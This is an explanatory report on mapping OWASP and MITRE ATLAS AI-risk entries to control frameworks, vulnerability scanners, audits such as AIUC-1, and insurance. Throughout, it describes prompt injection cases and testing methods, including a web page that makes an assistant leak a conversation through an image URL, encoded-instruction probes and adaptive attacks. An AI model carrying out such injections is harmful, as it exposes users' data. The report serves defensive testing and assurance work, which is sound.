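The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, invited public review of its draft *AICM mapping to NIST 600-1* (2025), which links its AI Controls Matrix to NIST AI 600-1. Reviewers had until June 16, 2025 to comment on whether the links were accurate and complete.

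Review matters more now that language models can write a whole mapping in minutes. The AI Controls Matrix has 243 control objectives and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework has 106 subcategories, which makes 25,758 possible pairs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* warns that there is no authoritative answer to check such a mapping against, and that a model's mistakes can be invisible on inspection. An overall accuracy figure doesn't solve this, because a mapping could be 95% accurate and still get every link for prompt injection wrong.

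### Prompt injection in four documents

In one of OWASP's examples, a web page makes an assistant leak a conversation through an image URL. A company might connect this attack to its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate through the following four items.

| Item | What it contains |
|---|---|
| LLM01:2026 | A risk, with advice to assume that attacks will get through and to limit what the model can do |
| AML.T0051 | An attacker's method |
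| SP 800-53, SI-10 | A requirement to "check the validity of" inputs that the organisation specifies |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.4 | A requirement to define and document how the organisation verifies and validates its AI system, with criteria |

The link from OWASP's LLM01 to ATLAS's AML.T0051 is the closest. But ATLAS describes what adversaries do, while OWASP's 2025 entry also covered accidents, such as the job applicant's polished résumé. Someone who uses the ATLAS technique instead loses those cases and OWASP's advice to developers.

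SAFE-AI links AML.T0051 to SI-10. Engineers usually meet SI-10 by checking that an input has the right format, such as a date in a date field or a name of reasonable length. The malicious web page passes all such checks because it is ordinary text. A company can therefore meet SI-10 as most assessors understand it while the assistant still leaks conversations.

The step from SI-10 to A.6.2.4 is the hardest in the chain to defend on meaning, because the two items mainly share the word "validation".

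In NIST SP 800-53, control SI-10 uses "validation" to mean checking each input as it arrives, while control A.6.2.4 in ISO/IEC 42001 uses it to mean checking whether the whole system suits its purpose. A company could make a good case that it meets A.6.2.4 by documenting a quarterly accuracy test of an AI assistant's summaries, with a pass mark of 95%, without ever trying a prompt injection.

AC-06, the least privilege control, would protect the company better than SI-10. It requires that users, and programs acting for them, have only the access they need. If the software that displays the answers can fetch images only from approved addresses, the leak fails even if the injection succeeds. But ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the company set out to reach, has no least privilege control because it deals with how an organisation manages AI. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security,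 covers access rights instead.

A direct link from LLM01 to A.6.2.4 would make more sense than the chain. The company could add injection attacks to its documented tests and set a maximum attack success rate as the pass criterion. It would have to choose both the tests and the criterion itself, because the ISO control does not mention prompt injection.

### What happens when people chain links

The OWASP crosswalk makes it easy to chain mappings because it links many frameworks to the same entries. Linking 25 frameworks directly to each other would take 25 × 24 / 2 = 300 tables, whereas linking each one to OWASP's entries takes 25. A compliance officer can then go from an ISO control to LLM01 and from there to a NIST control, although nobody has ever compared the two controls.

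Whether that works depends on the relationships. Treat each item as a set of measures, and suppose that every comparison uses the same basis.

| From A to B | From B to C | What follows for A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Any relationship | The same relationship as between B and C |
| Subset | Subset | A is a subset of C |
| Intersects with | Subset | They share something |
| Subset | Intersects with | Nothing certain |
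| Subset | Superset | Nothing certain |
| Intersects with | Intersects with | Nothing certain |

For the last row, let A = {filter inputs, limit tools}, B = {limit tools, review logs} and C = {review logs, train staff}. A and B both include limiting tools, and B and C both include reviewing logs, but A and C have no measures in common. A company could therefore do everything in A without doing anything in C.

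The row with a subset and a superset is a particular problem for broad ISO controls. Tests for injection and tests for accuracy both fit inside A.6.2.4, but a reader cannot infer anything about one from the other. If a crosswalk does not name its relationships, users cannot tell which row of the table applies.

If A supports B and B supports C, it is not safe to conclude that A supports C. Scarfone and colleagues caution that A may support B in a different way from how B supports C. They also note that software cannot convert "intersects with" into a supportive relationship, because the label means only that two items overlap and doesn't specify how. An expert has to compare the items again.

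FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a catalogue of controls for generative AI and maps it to a set of rules for detecting attacks. It calls the mapping "one-way and lossy" because the rules detect things close to what a control is meant to achieve but are not equivalent to it.

### From links to coverage scores

Crosswalks can also mislead by being too complete. According to Guilherme Junior, the April version mapped each of its 41 entries to specific controls in 20 frameworks. A company that followed just one of those frameworks would find a linked control for every OWASP risk, so it would score 100% on a simple count of covered risks. Scarfone and colleagues advise against mapping indirect or tenuous relationships because so many links would lose their value.

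The crosswalk's website offers a similar score. Users select the frameworks they follow and see their gaps, which Guilherme Junior says takes 60 seconds. The site labels a score "Self-Assessed" if the user only ticked boxes, and "Tool-Validated" if test results or reports back at least 20 of the 41 entries. Even a score with the top label can therefore leave risks untested, possibly including prompt injection.

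### Numbers that change between editions

OWASP numbers its LLM entries by rank, so a new ranking gives old numbers new meanings.

| Risk | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | LLM01 | LLM01 | LLM01 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | LLM06 | LLM02 | LLM02 |
| Excessive agency | LLM08 | LLM06 | LLM03 |
| Unbounded consumption (2023: model denial of service) | LLM04 | LLM10 | LLM06 |
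| Improper output handling (2023: insecure output handling) | LLM02 | LLM05 | LLM10 |

"LLM06" has meant leaked data, an agent with too much power, and runaway use of computing resources in different editions of the list. Only the first two entries of the 2025 list kept their numbers in 2026. A company that matches an old report against the new list by number could send a finding about excessive permissions to the team that manages cloud costs.

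This mistake is easy to make in software. The April crosswalk used the 2025 list, and its documentation shows programmers how to look up an entry by its code, "LLM01", without the year. A program that looks up "LLM06" this way would get excessive agency from that version. If a later version switched to the 2026 list, the same lookup could return unbounded consumption without causing an error.

ATLAS handles this better because its numbers do not depend on rank. The copy of ATLAS in SAFE-AI places prompt injection under four tactics, including persistence and privilege escalation, while EC-Council's 2026 guide places it under execution, but the technique's identifier is still AML.T0051. OWASP could avoid most of the confusion by giving each risk a permanent identifier and publishing the rank separately. Until it does, the year in "LLM06:2025" is an essential part of the name.

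### Why loose links still bring in users

A federal agency should already have most of the 100 controls in SAFE-AI. NIST sorts agency systems into low, moderate and high impact by how much harm a breach would do, and sets a baseline of controls for each level. Kressel and colleagues label the SAFE-AI controls with these baselines. Counting the labels gives 52 controls that apply at every level and another 26 that apply from moderate upwards, so an agency with a moderate-impact system should already have 78 of the 100.

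The agency should already have every control mapped to prompt injection, because the two rows contain seven different controls and all of them belong to the moderate baseline. It can add the ATLAS technique, AML.T0051, to its security plan and point to controls that it put in place before it had a chatbot, so the mapping alone adds no protection.

The crosswalk also helps companies with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems but leaves the company to identify those risks. OWASP's ten named risks are a reasonable start, and the crosswalk supplies references that an auditor will recognise. A security manager who wants money for injection tests can also present them as part of an ISO obligation the company has already accepted, which is usually easier than justifying them with a volunteer project's list.

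Crosswalks give the catalogues authority even when the individual links are poor. Once a company lists OWASP's LLM01 next to an ISO control in its risk register, its staff, auditors and suppliers have to know what LLM01 means. The two references look alike in the register, although ISO has not endorsed the OWASP entry.

SAFE-AI can be useful to an agency that adapts the controls as well as citing them. Kressel and colleagues note that an agency may need to modify the control descriptions in its security plan. For SI-10, the plan could require staff to treat every retrieved web page as untrusted and to test the assistant with hidden instructions. An assessor could then check for both measures, and validating a date field would not be enough to meet the control.

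## How scanners and red-team reports use the entries

If a security plan requires staff to test an assistant with hidden instructions, a scanner can do most of the work of writing those instructions and judging the replies. It sends prepared attacks to the AI system and scores the responses. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists Microsoft's PyRIT, Nvidia's garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted scanners.

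Testers can select tests in garak and Promptfoo by OWASP entry, such as LLM01. But the two tools run different tests for LLM01, and a clean result from either is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

### From an entry to a test

garak is a free command-line tool with more than 190 probes, each of which sends prompts aimed at one kind of weakness. Its developers tag every probe with the risks it covers, using the OWASP LLM list and several other schemes, including CWE and the EU AI Act. To check a chatbot for prompt injection, a tester selects the tag "owasp:llm01", and garak runs the probes that carry it.

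One family of these probes encodes an instruction so that it doesn't look like ordinary text. By default, garak collects five replies to each prompt, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. A detector then scores each reply. Some detectors search for keywords, and others are models trained to classify text. Under the default rule in garak's *Scan evaluation*, a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a hit, or successful attack. Testers can group the results by OWASP entry, which puts the encoding probes under LLM01 with the other prompt injection tests.

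OWASP's entry describes prompt injection but supplies no official test set, so garak's developers had to decide which attacks belong under the tag.

NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026) describes how Promptfoo uses one language model to write attacks suited to the application and another to grade the target's replies. The setting "owasp:llm:01" selects the kinds of attack. The tester can then add what Promptfoo calls strategies, which rework the prompts, for instance by wrapping them in a known jailbreak template.

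| | garak | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Come from tagged probes, some fixed and some adaptive | A model writes them for the application |
| Scoring | Keywords or a classifier, depending on the probe | A grading model |
| Threshold | 0.5, unless the tester changes it | The grader's decision to pass or fail |
| Results | Success rates, grouped by entry on request | A report card with a severity for each entry |

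A tester could write "LLM01 tested" after using either garak or Promptfoo. Suppose a shop's chatbot resists all of garak's tagged probes but fails against an attack that Promptfoo's model wrote based on the shop's refund policy. The garak report would show a pass and the Promptfoo report a failure, and both would be accurate about the tests that were run.

Some entries are a poor fit for this kind of testing. Data poisoning happens before an attacker sends a prompt, and Promptfoo's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the tool can only look for its effects. The tool's poisoning setting checks for harmful output, hallucination and overreliance (accepting a user's false assumptions), and its misinformation setting also runs the last two checks. A chatbot that invents facts could therefore fail the poisoning test even if nobody had poisoned its data, while one with a well-hidden backdoor would probably pass.

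The tool's ATLAS settings are organized by tactic, and its tests can match these categories even less well. In ATLAS, "Resource Development" covers an attacker's own preparations, such as acquiring tools. According to Promptfoo's MITRE ATLAS guide, the tests for this tactic check whether the target will help with cybercrime, illegal drugs or weapons. These tests can find a real problem in a chatbot, but they don't detect whether anyone is preparing to attack it.

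The same guide marks the tactic "AI Model Access" as a "coverage gap" with no direct checks, but later describes a scan against all ATLAS tactics. A report that repeated only the second statement would overstate what the tool had checked.

Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* lists built-in scenarios with names such as Jailbreak, Leakage and Scam, so testers who need an OWASP or ATLAS identifier have to add it themselves. Dreadnode's *Scorers Reference* attaches a label to a scoring rule, citing ASI02 from OWASP's agentic list in its check on whether an agent selects tools safely.

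### Mistakes in scoring

In PyRIT's early days, a scorer might look for the word "Sorry" to decide whether a model had refused. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes how Microsoft switched to language models as judges and found that these judges flagged harmless replies that sounded dangerous and missed harmful content behind polite disclaimers. Microsoft's red team and outside experts then graded several hundred replies by hand, and the company now measures its scorers against those grades.

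A wrong verdict can also cut a test short. PyRIT ends a multi-turn attack when the judge returns a verdict of success. If that verdict is wrong, the tool stops before an attempt that might have worked.

In an early comparison, *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four language models with about 5,000 prompts. They labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' verdicts. garak's attacks were the most effective, with success rates from roughly 20% to nearly 70% depending on the type of attack. But in its worst category, its scoring had a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks, so a tool with strong attacks can still score them poorly. PyRIT's scoring was the most reliable. All four tools have changed since 2024, so the results can't be used to rank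 today's versions.

The developers of garak now test detectors too. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* defines precision as the share of flagged replies that are real hits, and recall as the share of real hits that the detector flags. It combines them into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

garak's developers call an F1 between 0.6 and 0.8 "good". A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.64, so it would earn that grade while missing half of all successful attacks. They have also not evaluated every detector.

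Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *GreyZone*, did not rely on the tools' own verdicts. They set up ten open-source agent applications, including a banking assistant and an online shop, and wrote 46 scenarios in which an attacker tries to break a specific security rule. In one, the shop's assistant must not send a customer's account and order details to an outside seller. A separate program checks the outgoing email for real customer data, so the attack doesn't count as a success if the assistant merely claims to have sent it.

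Zhou and colleagues tested PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode and DeepTeam, and found verified success rates between 21.0% and 25.4%. Together, the tools succeeded in 18 of the 46 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, the best tool's rate corresponds to about 12 scenarios on an average run, so it would have missed about a third of the 18.

The other 28 scenarios are harder to interpret because the applications may have been secure, or the attacks may have been too weak or may never have reached the agent. Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark because when a tool finds nothing, its result doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

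### What a clean scan shows

Giskard, which makes one of the scanners in the 2024 comparison, warns users that a scan that finds nothing "does not mean your agent is safe".

Suppose a scanner makes 300 attempts at prompt injection and none succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the largest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

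p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 3/300 = 1%.

If a tester makes 300 attempts and none succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At that rate, a system that receives 10,000 attacks a day, of the same kinds and in the same proportions as those tested, would fail about 100 times a day. The real rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 clean attempts cannot establish that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need about 30,000 clean attempts.

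The attempts are often not independent. By default, garak collects five replies per prompt, so 300 attempts come from only 60 prompts. If the five replies to each prompt all passed or all failed, the test would contain only 60 independent attempts, and the bound would be 3/60, or 5%, which allows 500 failures a day. Replies to the same prompt usually agree only partly, so the right bound is between 1% (3/300) and 5%.

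The bound also rises when the detector misses successful attacks. If it misses half of them, 300 clean results are compatible with a success rate of about 2%. According to garak's *Reporting*, the tool's confidence intervals can account for detector errors, but they assume a perfect detector when the tool has no accuracy figures.

Attackers can also retry, so garak calculates "hit@k", the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts. If every prompt works on exactly one of five attempts, the ordinary success rate is 20%, but hit@5 is 100%. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

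All these figures apply only to the mix of attacks in the test. An attacker who adapts reads each reply, works out what the system blocks and changes the next attempt. That attempt is no longer a random draw from the tester's mix, so the success rate in the test doesn't limit how likely it is to succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks got past defences that had looked strong against fixed sets of prompts. A scanner that runs adaptive attacks therefore gives a better test, though a skilled person may still try something the scanner's programmers did not think of.

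A system can even pass a scan because its model is too limited to follow the attack. In an example from garak's documentation, an old GPT-3 model was vulnerable to only two kinds of encoded injection, while a newer ChatGPT model was much more susceptible. The old model probably could not decode most of the instructions. A company that upgrades its model should repeat the scan, even if the old model passed.

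### Comparing two suppliers

Shared labels encourage buyers to compare suppliers. If one supplier reports a 4% attack success rate under LLM01 and another reports 9.5%, the first looks safer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons often have no sound basis. For a comparison to be sound, both figures must accurately measure quantities that are worth comparing. Their analogy is a medical study that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

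The way a tester counts retries can cause this problem. Suppose that attacks on one system always succeed with 20% of the prompts and never with the rest, while attacks on another succeed 20% of the time with every prompt. With one attempt per prompt, both systems have an attack success rate of 20%. With five attempts per prompt, where one success is enough, the first stays at 20% and the second rises to 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they raised a model's temperature, the setting that makes its replies more random. The average success rate for single attempts barely changed except at the highest settings, but individual prompts' chances of success changed a lot.

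Differences between judges can produce the gap between the two suppliers by themselves. The reported rate is

recall × p + false alarm rate × (1 − p).

Suppose two suppliers' systems each fail in 5% of attempts. Using a judge with 60% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would give a measured failure rate of about 4%, while using one with 95% recall and a 5% false alarm rate would give 9.5%. A buyer who awarded the contract based on the lower rate would choose the supplier whose judge missed more failures.

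garak's developers are blunt about the limits of their scores. In garak's *FAQ*, they ask whether the results have scientific validity and answer "No", because scores from different probes do not share a scale. garak also compares a system with a set of other recently tested models. When the developers update that set, the system's relative score can change although the system has not. Grades for a group of probes follow the worst result, so a new, harder probe under the LLM01 tag could lower the grade in the same way.

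The prompts also have to suit the application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, where the attack success rate can mislead if the attacks have nothing to do with banking. The review adds that a rate measured in one session may not be reproducible, and suggests averaging over repeated runs.

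A buyer can avoid most of these problems by testing both systems itself with the same prompts, number of attempts and scoring. A company comparing scans of its own system before and after a change can avoid them the same way, if it also keeps the tool's version and settings fixed. garak logs every prompt, reply and score, so an auditor can check the individual results used to calculate a percentage.

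### Labels in published reports

Penetration testing firms use the entries to plan and present their work. SecureLayer7's *OWASP LLM Top 10* describes engagements in which the testers first identify which of the ten risks apply to the client. A read-only assistant without tools, for instance, rarely needs tests for excessive agency. The testers then run a library of attacks for each relevant entry and build new ones by hand when an attack partly works. The attacks built by hand matter most because they come closest to what a real attacker would do. The firm's reports have notes for each entry, so an auditor can see which risks the testers covered. This is a vendor's account of its own service, but it shows what clients are offered.

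Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, maps the techniques it uses to ATT&CK and ATLAS where it can. This lets readers see when findings about different products involve the same method. For each finding, the team also records the system, the kind of attacker and the weakness.

AI developers also use MITRE's labels in threat reports, though the labels often come from ATT&CK. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how state-backed hackers were using language models, and Microsoft published a list of these uses mapped to ATT&CK or ATLAS. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described a Chinese hacking operation that used Claude in 12 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics. In these cases the attackers used AI as a tool against other targets, whereas ATLAS mainly describes attacks on AI systems. A "MITRE mapping" in a threat report is therefore not necessarily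 evidence that anyone uses ATLAS.

Vendors also mention the catalogues when they sell testing products. When Microsoft (2025) introduced its AI Red Teaming Agent, it cited the OWASP list and ATLAS as summaries of common security and safety problems. Customers who hear about the risks this way will probably expect test results to use the same terms.

Researchers can also turn the catalogues' defensive advice into tests. Wilson (2025), in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, automated tests of an ATLAS mitigation against prompt injection. The tests run while developers are still building the system. Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE's own first scenarios for imitating attacks on AI include prompt injection against company chatbots. The team plans to release the code and connect it to Caldera, MITRE's tool for simulating intrusions. MITRE would then provide both the name of an attack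 and a way to try it.

Reports can use labels more reliably to sort findings than to claim coverage. One reproducible attack is enough to support a finding of LLM01, but a claim to have covered LLM01 could be based on ten stock prompts or three weeks of work by specialists. To make the coverage claim useful, a tester would have to add a few lines giving the edition of the list, the number of different prompts and attempts, the scoring method with its known error rate, and whether the attacks adapted to the replies.

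### Why the labels are hard to abandon

Even if a company with two years of findings under OWASP's names preferred another scheme, switching would mean relabelling old findings to see trends, changing scanner settings and explaining the new names to suppliers. Promptfoo's guide still followed the 2025 order in September, after OWASP had renumbered most of the entries. Users have put up with this confusion, which suggests that switching to another catalogue would be more trouble.

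The labels also connect tools' results to other records. The scanner garak can convert its results into reports for AVID, a public database of AI failures, and AVID's *Database* supports mapping its records to ATLAS. A researcher who files a result there has a reason to use names that others can search for.

OWASP and the toolmakers promote each other. OWASP lists Promptfoo as a security product for generative AI, and Promptfoo mentions this in its guide to OWASP's list of risks. The OWASP AI Exchange reviews testing tools in *AI security testing*, and it worked with the Cloud Security Alliance on *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming*. *Evaluating PyRIT* examines how well the tool supports tests for memory poisoning and tool misuse, and identifies gaps. Such reviews can improve the tools, but they also make toolmakers more likely to build their next tests around risks OWASP has already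 named.

In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative to ATLAS and the OWASP lists, which they argue each cover only part of the field. They list 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques, and suggest using them to design red-team tests. Their comparison marks Cisco's framework as meeting all seven criteria, as expected given that Cisco chose them. Even if the framework is better, a tester who reports "AITech-1.1" will usually have to explain that it means direct prompt injection. Cisco could make the switch easier with a table linking its numbers to OWASP's, but that would also give people another reason to know OWASP's numbers.

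The shared vocabulary saves security teams work. A company might scan its model with garak, scan the finished application with Promptfoo and hire an outside tester. If all three find the same injection flaw and file it under LLM01, the security team can see that the findings belong together and may need only one repair. Without common names, someone would have to read three descriptions closely to discover this.

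Testing suffers when the list determines the test plan. A tester with five days to "cover the OWASP Top 10" may notice on the second day that an assistant behaves strangely when two customers share an account. If the contract requires a result for all ten entries, the tester has a reason to move on instead of investigating. The final report will have ten complete rows but may not mention the strange behaviour.

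Zhou and colleagues' method offers a way around this. They started from what each application must never do, such as send customer data to an outside seller, and then looked for ways to make it happen. A company can plan its tests this way and label its findings with OWASP or ATLAS entries afterward. It could still compare results with others, and its report would still include failures without a label.

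## How audits, certificates, contracts and insurance use the entries

A company that buys an AI agent often cannot test it freely, because the supplier runs the system. The buyer can instead ask for an audit report, a certificate, a promise in the contract or proof of insurance. OWASP and ATLAS entries influence all of these, but usually indirectly, because auditors work from requirements that another organisation has written and insurers work from the wording of their policies.

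### From an entry to an audit question

LLM01 names a risk, and an auditor cannot mark a risk as passed or failed. Someone must first turn the risk into a question about a particular system, then decide what evidence would answer the question and how good that evidence must be. OWASP does this in its AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), which supplies detailed controls for the risks in the Top 10 lists.

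AIUC-1 is a commercial standard of the same kind, written for AI agents. It is published by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched in July 2025 and also sells insurance. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the July 2026 release of the standard. That release has 51 active requirements. The table lists the four closest to prompt injection, rephrased as questions.

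| Requirement | Question for the company | Evidence an auditor could accept |
|---|---|---|
| B001, third-party testing | Has an outsider attacked the agent in the past three months? | Test cases, methods and results, with an owner and deadline for each repair |
| B002, detection | Would anyone notice an injection attempt? | Alerts, logs of suspected attacks, quarterly reviews of the detection rules |
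| B005, input filtering | Does a filter check input before the model reads it? | The filter's settings and its thresholds for blocking |
| B006, unauthorised actions | What stops the agent from going beyond its task? | A list of approved services, settings that block all others, alerts on attempts to reach them |

For B006, an auditor checking whether a web page can make an assistant leak a conversation through an image address would need more than a written policy that agents must not leak data. The auditor could accept the setting that lets the software fetch images only from approved addresses, plus a log from a test in which the software blocked a request to another address.

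B001 is harder to judge because its text sets no maximum attack success rate. If the testers' injections succeed in 8% of attempts, the company can still satisfy the wording by recording the result, assigning someone to fix the problem and setting a deadline that reflects its severity.

B001 suggests NIST's AI 100-2 taxonomy as its list of attacks, citing the 2023 edition although NIST published a new one in March 2025. B001 is the requirement closest to LLM01, but it names neither OWASP nor ATLAS.

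AIUC also divides its measures into "shoulds", which include filtering input and restricting the agent to approved services, and "mays". Human approval for sensitive actions is a "may", which AIUC treats as supplementary, although OWASP's 2025 entry recommended it alongside the other two. An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if it can send large payments without human approval.

### How AIUC certifies an agent

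Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026). Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm that AIUC has accredited. The company seeking certification first decides which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards and help to close them. AIUC then tests the agents with prompt injections and other adversarial attacks, and an accredited auditor examines the evidence. Finally, AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

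Sensiba, another audit firm, reports that auditors examine production code, configuration and logs as well as policies, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. Sensiba sells these audits, so it has a reason to stress how thorough they are.

An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, which sells customer service agents. AIUC says changes such as a different model version, a new tool or wider permissions should trigger a new assessment, and its standard calls for internal testing before major changes. But a supplier could give an agent access to payroll records the week after a quarterly test, and nobody outside the company would have to test the new setup by attacking it until the next quarterly test.

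The supplier also has a lot of freedom over scope. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify and with which tools and data. Sigman says companies with several agents typically start with the riskiest, but a supplier that wanted a certificate quickly could start with the least risky.

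### Who checks AIUC

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Zeltser, a security executive, compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and many ratings were too generous. By contrast, separate accreditation bodies supervise the certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* advertises AIUC-1 audits and mentions three such accreditations, but all three are for the ISO standard.

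AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, since they would lose on claims against certified agents. How strong that incentive is depends on who pays the claims. Leung and colleagues describe AIUC as a managing general agent, which means that it writes policies backed by other insurers' capital. Let F be what AIUC earns in fees and commission by certifying and insuring a weak agent, E the extra claims to expect from it, and s the share of those claims that AIUC bears. Its expected gain is

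F − s × E.

If, for illustration, F = $50,000 and E = $400,000, AIUC would lose $350,000 if it bore every claim but gain $10,000 if it bore a tenth. The insurers behind it could end the arrangement after heavy losses, which restores some of the incentive. But a company that takes the certificate without the insurance pays a fee and brings no claims.

AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the Financial Stability Board and wrote that certification is not assurance that a particular deployment is safe. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers can produce "correlated false confidence".

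### The crosswalk to OWASP's agentic list

The main link between AIUC-1 and OWASP is a crosswalk, published on May 25, 2026, that maps AIUC-1 to the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. A certified supplier can use it to look up which agentic risks its controls address, and a developer can use it to find AIUC-1 controls for an OWASP entry. According to OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), the crosswalk also identifies eight priority areas where AIUC-1 may need new or stronger requirements, including agent identity, containment while the agent runs, supply chain attestation (proof of where components came from) and checks on the structure of data.

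AIUC's July release, seven weeks later, contains measures on all four of these subjects: a unique, verifiable identity for each agent, closed environments for code that agents run, signed software components, and checks on the format of data passed to tools. But all of them are optional ("may") measures, so a certified agent might have none of them. A buyer who sees the crosswalk could easily assume that the certificate covers the whole OWASP list.

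The gap analysis is still a good use of a catalogue. OWASP's volunteers compared AIUC's commercial standard with a public list and told AIUC and everyone else where the standard fell short, though AIUC doesn't have to close the gaps.

### HITRUST, the Cloud Security Alliance and FINOS

HITRUST, a US company whose security certificates are common in health care, added an AI security certification in late 2024. One of its draft requirements calls for AI-specific security assessments, such as red teaming, at least once a year, while AIUC tests every quarter. The requirement lists poisoning and model inversion (reconstructing training data from a model's replies) as example threats.

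Another draft requirement shows how an audit can end up checking paperwork. HITRUST asks an organisation to evaluate, at least twice a year, whether it needs more protection against evasion and poisoning attacks, and to implement whatever it finds necessary. If a company concludes each time that it needs nothing more, the evaluation is all it can show the assessor. The assessor can check that the document exists and is recent, but needs expertise to judge whether its conclusion is right.

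In its AI Controls Matrix, the Cloud Security Alliance tells application providers to review their audit policy every year and to incorporate into it advice from frameworks such as the OWASP LLM Top 10. A provider could do so by adding a paragraph on the ten risks. In its auditing guidelines for companies that use AI, the Alliance asks for an independent assessment at least once a year and for evidence that the people who run the AI systems do not control the assessment.

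The Cloud Security Alliance also keeps the STAR Registry, a public list where companies document their security. It added AIUC-1 to the registry in June 2026 (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026), and SecurityBrief UK reports that listed companies with the certificate can now display an AIUC-1 trustmark. Sensiba says that the Alliance and MITRE helped develop AIUC-1. A buyer who sees a registry entry, a certificate and a mapping to ATLAS may therefore be seeing the work of overlapping groups.

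Banks work through the FINOS catalogue of risks and controls before they approve an AI system, and their own reviewers judge the evidence. A bank knows its systems better than an outside auditor would, but its customers have to trust its own assessment.

Several organisations claim to have been first in AI security certification. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, said in Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025) that his company was the first with a standard precise enough to audit against, though HITRUST's certification came before AIUC's launch. The OWASP AI Exchange claims the first AI security certification. Such claims mean little unless the buyer knows what the certificate covers, because a person who passed an exam, a company's management system and a single AI agent can all be "certified" in AI security.

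### What a buyer can put in a contract

Buyers have good reasons to want a common standard. If 300 business customers each sent a supplier their own 100-question security form every year, its staff would have to write 30,000 answers, most of them about the same few risks, and few of the customers could judge the answers. One competent audit would serve them all better. John Bautista, a partner at the law firm Orrick who helped create AIUC-1, told Fortune (2025) that legal ambiguity was holding up adoption and that companies needed "one clear standard".

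Buyers may check only whether the supplier has a certificate and stop asking whether the agent is safe with their payroll data. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls. Buyers should therefore ask for the report behind the certificate and check that it covers the agent, model version, tools and data they will use.

The contract can then make these details binding. A supplier could satisfy a clause that it "maintains AIUC-1 certification" with a certificate for a different agent. A better clause would name the agent and require the supplier to hand over the results of each quarterly test and give notice before changing the model, the tools or the permissions. If the parties want to use OWASP entries, they can attach a specific duty to each one. Under LLM01, for example, the supplier could promise that the agent will never send data to an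 address outside an agreed list, which the buyer can test.

Insurance can also support a contractual promise. Leung and colleagues describe aiSure, a product through which the reinsurer Munich Re backs an AI supplier's performance guarantee to its customers. Such a guarantee needs a definition of underperformance, which neither an OWASP entry nor B001 provides.

### Which AI risks insurers say they cover

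In May 2026 Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, most of them from OWASP and MITRE catalogues, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. The 26 were 14 products that offer AI cover, six older kinds of policy such as cyber and directors' liability insurance, and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations from public material, with language models helping to find sources, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

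| Position on the threat | Combinations | Share of all | Share where insurers take a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressly covered | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | 67.8% | not applicable |

The figures for cover are upper limits. If an insurer's product page named "hallucination", the coders counted it as covered, although the policy might contain conditions that bar a claim. AIUC had the broadest cover, with 44 of the 55 threats expressly covered, but this count measures how broadly it describes its product. The choice of catalogue also affects the percentages. Ten of the threats come from an OWASP list on agents' add-on skills that was still in incubation, and no insurer in the study had updated its wording for them.

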